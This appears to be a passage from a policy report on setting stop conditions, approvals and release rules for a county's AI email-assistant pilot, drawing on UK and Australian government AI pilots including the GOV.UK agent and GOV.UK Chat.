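Most of the county's stop rules apply whatever the cause of a failure, so they can work even for failures nobody imagined. The weekly audit counts wrong drafts whether they come from an old fee table or something new, and the pilot ends after 40 working days even if nobody has noticed a problem. The audit can still miss unexpected harm, such as when an applicant misunderstands an accurate reply, gives up and never complains. The office should therefore be able to add stop conditions during the pilot, but not remove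 them.

Stopping a service can also harm people. For this reason, M-25-21 lets a chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and review it every year. The possible harm is a weak reason to keep a new pilot running, because clerks were doing all the work by hand the week before. It becomes a much stronger reason once the office has reassigned those clerks, so regular use needs partial stops and a properly staffed fallback.

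The complaint that paperwork delays learning is worth examining, since governments also lose something when useful tools arrive late. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) ran a group of AI projects to learn what helps and hinders adoption. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (GDS, 2026) reports that moving beyond pilots was slow and costly, and that the common barriers were proving value early, procurement and the state of the data. Safety paperwork isn't among them, but GDS was reporting on its own programme, and this evidence is about expanding pilots rather than starting them.

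Setting criteria early may save time. The Digital Transformation Agency describes an unnamed Australian agency that tested AI for sorting incoming correspondence. Before development began, the team agreed on measures of processing time, accuracy and staff workload. The results beat the targets, and managers quickly approved a pilot. The account gives no figures and is a success story written to teach a lesson, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

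The county's tests would add about three weeks, including two for the shadow run, which is also a way to learn. That delay would be excessive for a trial that uses invented cases and reaches nobody outside the office. A pilot should have a written stop boundary before it uses real people's data or affects their cases. For a narrow workflow, the boundary takes about a page.

### What the UK has published about its agent pilot

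The UK is testing an agent for GOV.UK, the government's website and app. *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, published by the government in August 2025, describes an optional service that might eventually fill in forms, book appointments and update the address on a driving licence. The government planned to spend six to twelve months on a prototype and evaluate it before each new stage. If every stage succeeded, a national rollout could begin in late 2027.

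*GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), a tender from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), limited the first version to people entering or returning to work. The estimated contract dates were October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. The department chose Anthropic, in a decision announced on 27 January, according to AI News (2026). The assistant is meant to give career advice, help people find training and direct them to services. Anthropic says the assistant will keep context between visits, and users will control what it remembers and can opt out at any time.

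These are real limits on purpose and data, but the published material leaves out much of what a boundary document would contain. There appears to be no public list of which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. The government hasn't published stop conditions or the standard for moving to the next stage, and no results from the agent pilot seem to be public as of early December 2026. Officials may have written all of this down internally, but an outsider can't check whether they set the standard before they saw the results.

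More information is public about GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions but doesn't act for people. Its designers restricted it to government guidance. During the website pilot, they found that it sometimes gave no answer because of how a user had phrased a question, and they began to fix this. DSIT's transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes how staff monitor answer quality and malicious use. The service was added to the GOV.UK app in May 2026, after the pilots, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

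Some detail of the department's research on agents is also public. Kowalczyk's *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* describes giving an agent in a test environment a map of government services and instructions for choosing among them. A test environment is a sensible place to begin because a wrong choice there affects nobody.

A newer British project has announced some conditions before starting. From January 2027, government engineers will work with the Liverpool City Region to build AI tools that help advisers support young people who are out of work or education. The partners must have data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments in place before they use personal information, and trained professionals will make every decision about a young person's support (Cabinet Office, *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work*, 2026). Residents can already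 hold the project to these two commitments, but the announcement gives no conditions for stopping and doesn't describe the tools as agents.

### The county's release rules

The county adds these rules to its boundary document.

- No real email reaches the assistant, even in the shadow run, until the lawyer and data owner have signed and the supplier's contract is in force.
- The pilot starts only after the assistant passes all four tests. The supervisor, the case-system administrator and the signing official then sign for one exact version, after the signing official has answered the internal auditor's concerns in writing.
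- The approval lapses if the pilot hasn't started within 30 days, or if anyone makes a change that requires a new signature.
- Renewal notices explain that an AI assistant helps with email, and give the address for applicants who want only a clerk.
- Before the first day, the county publishes the three lists of actions, the stop rules and the end date. It leaves out details that would help an attacker, such as the exact hourly limits.
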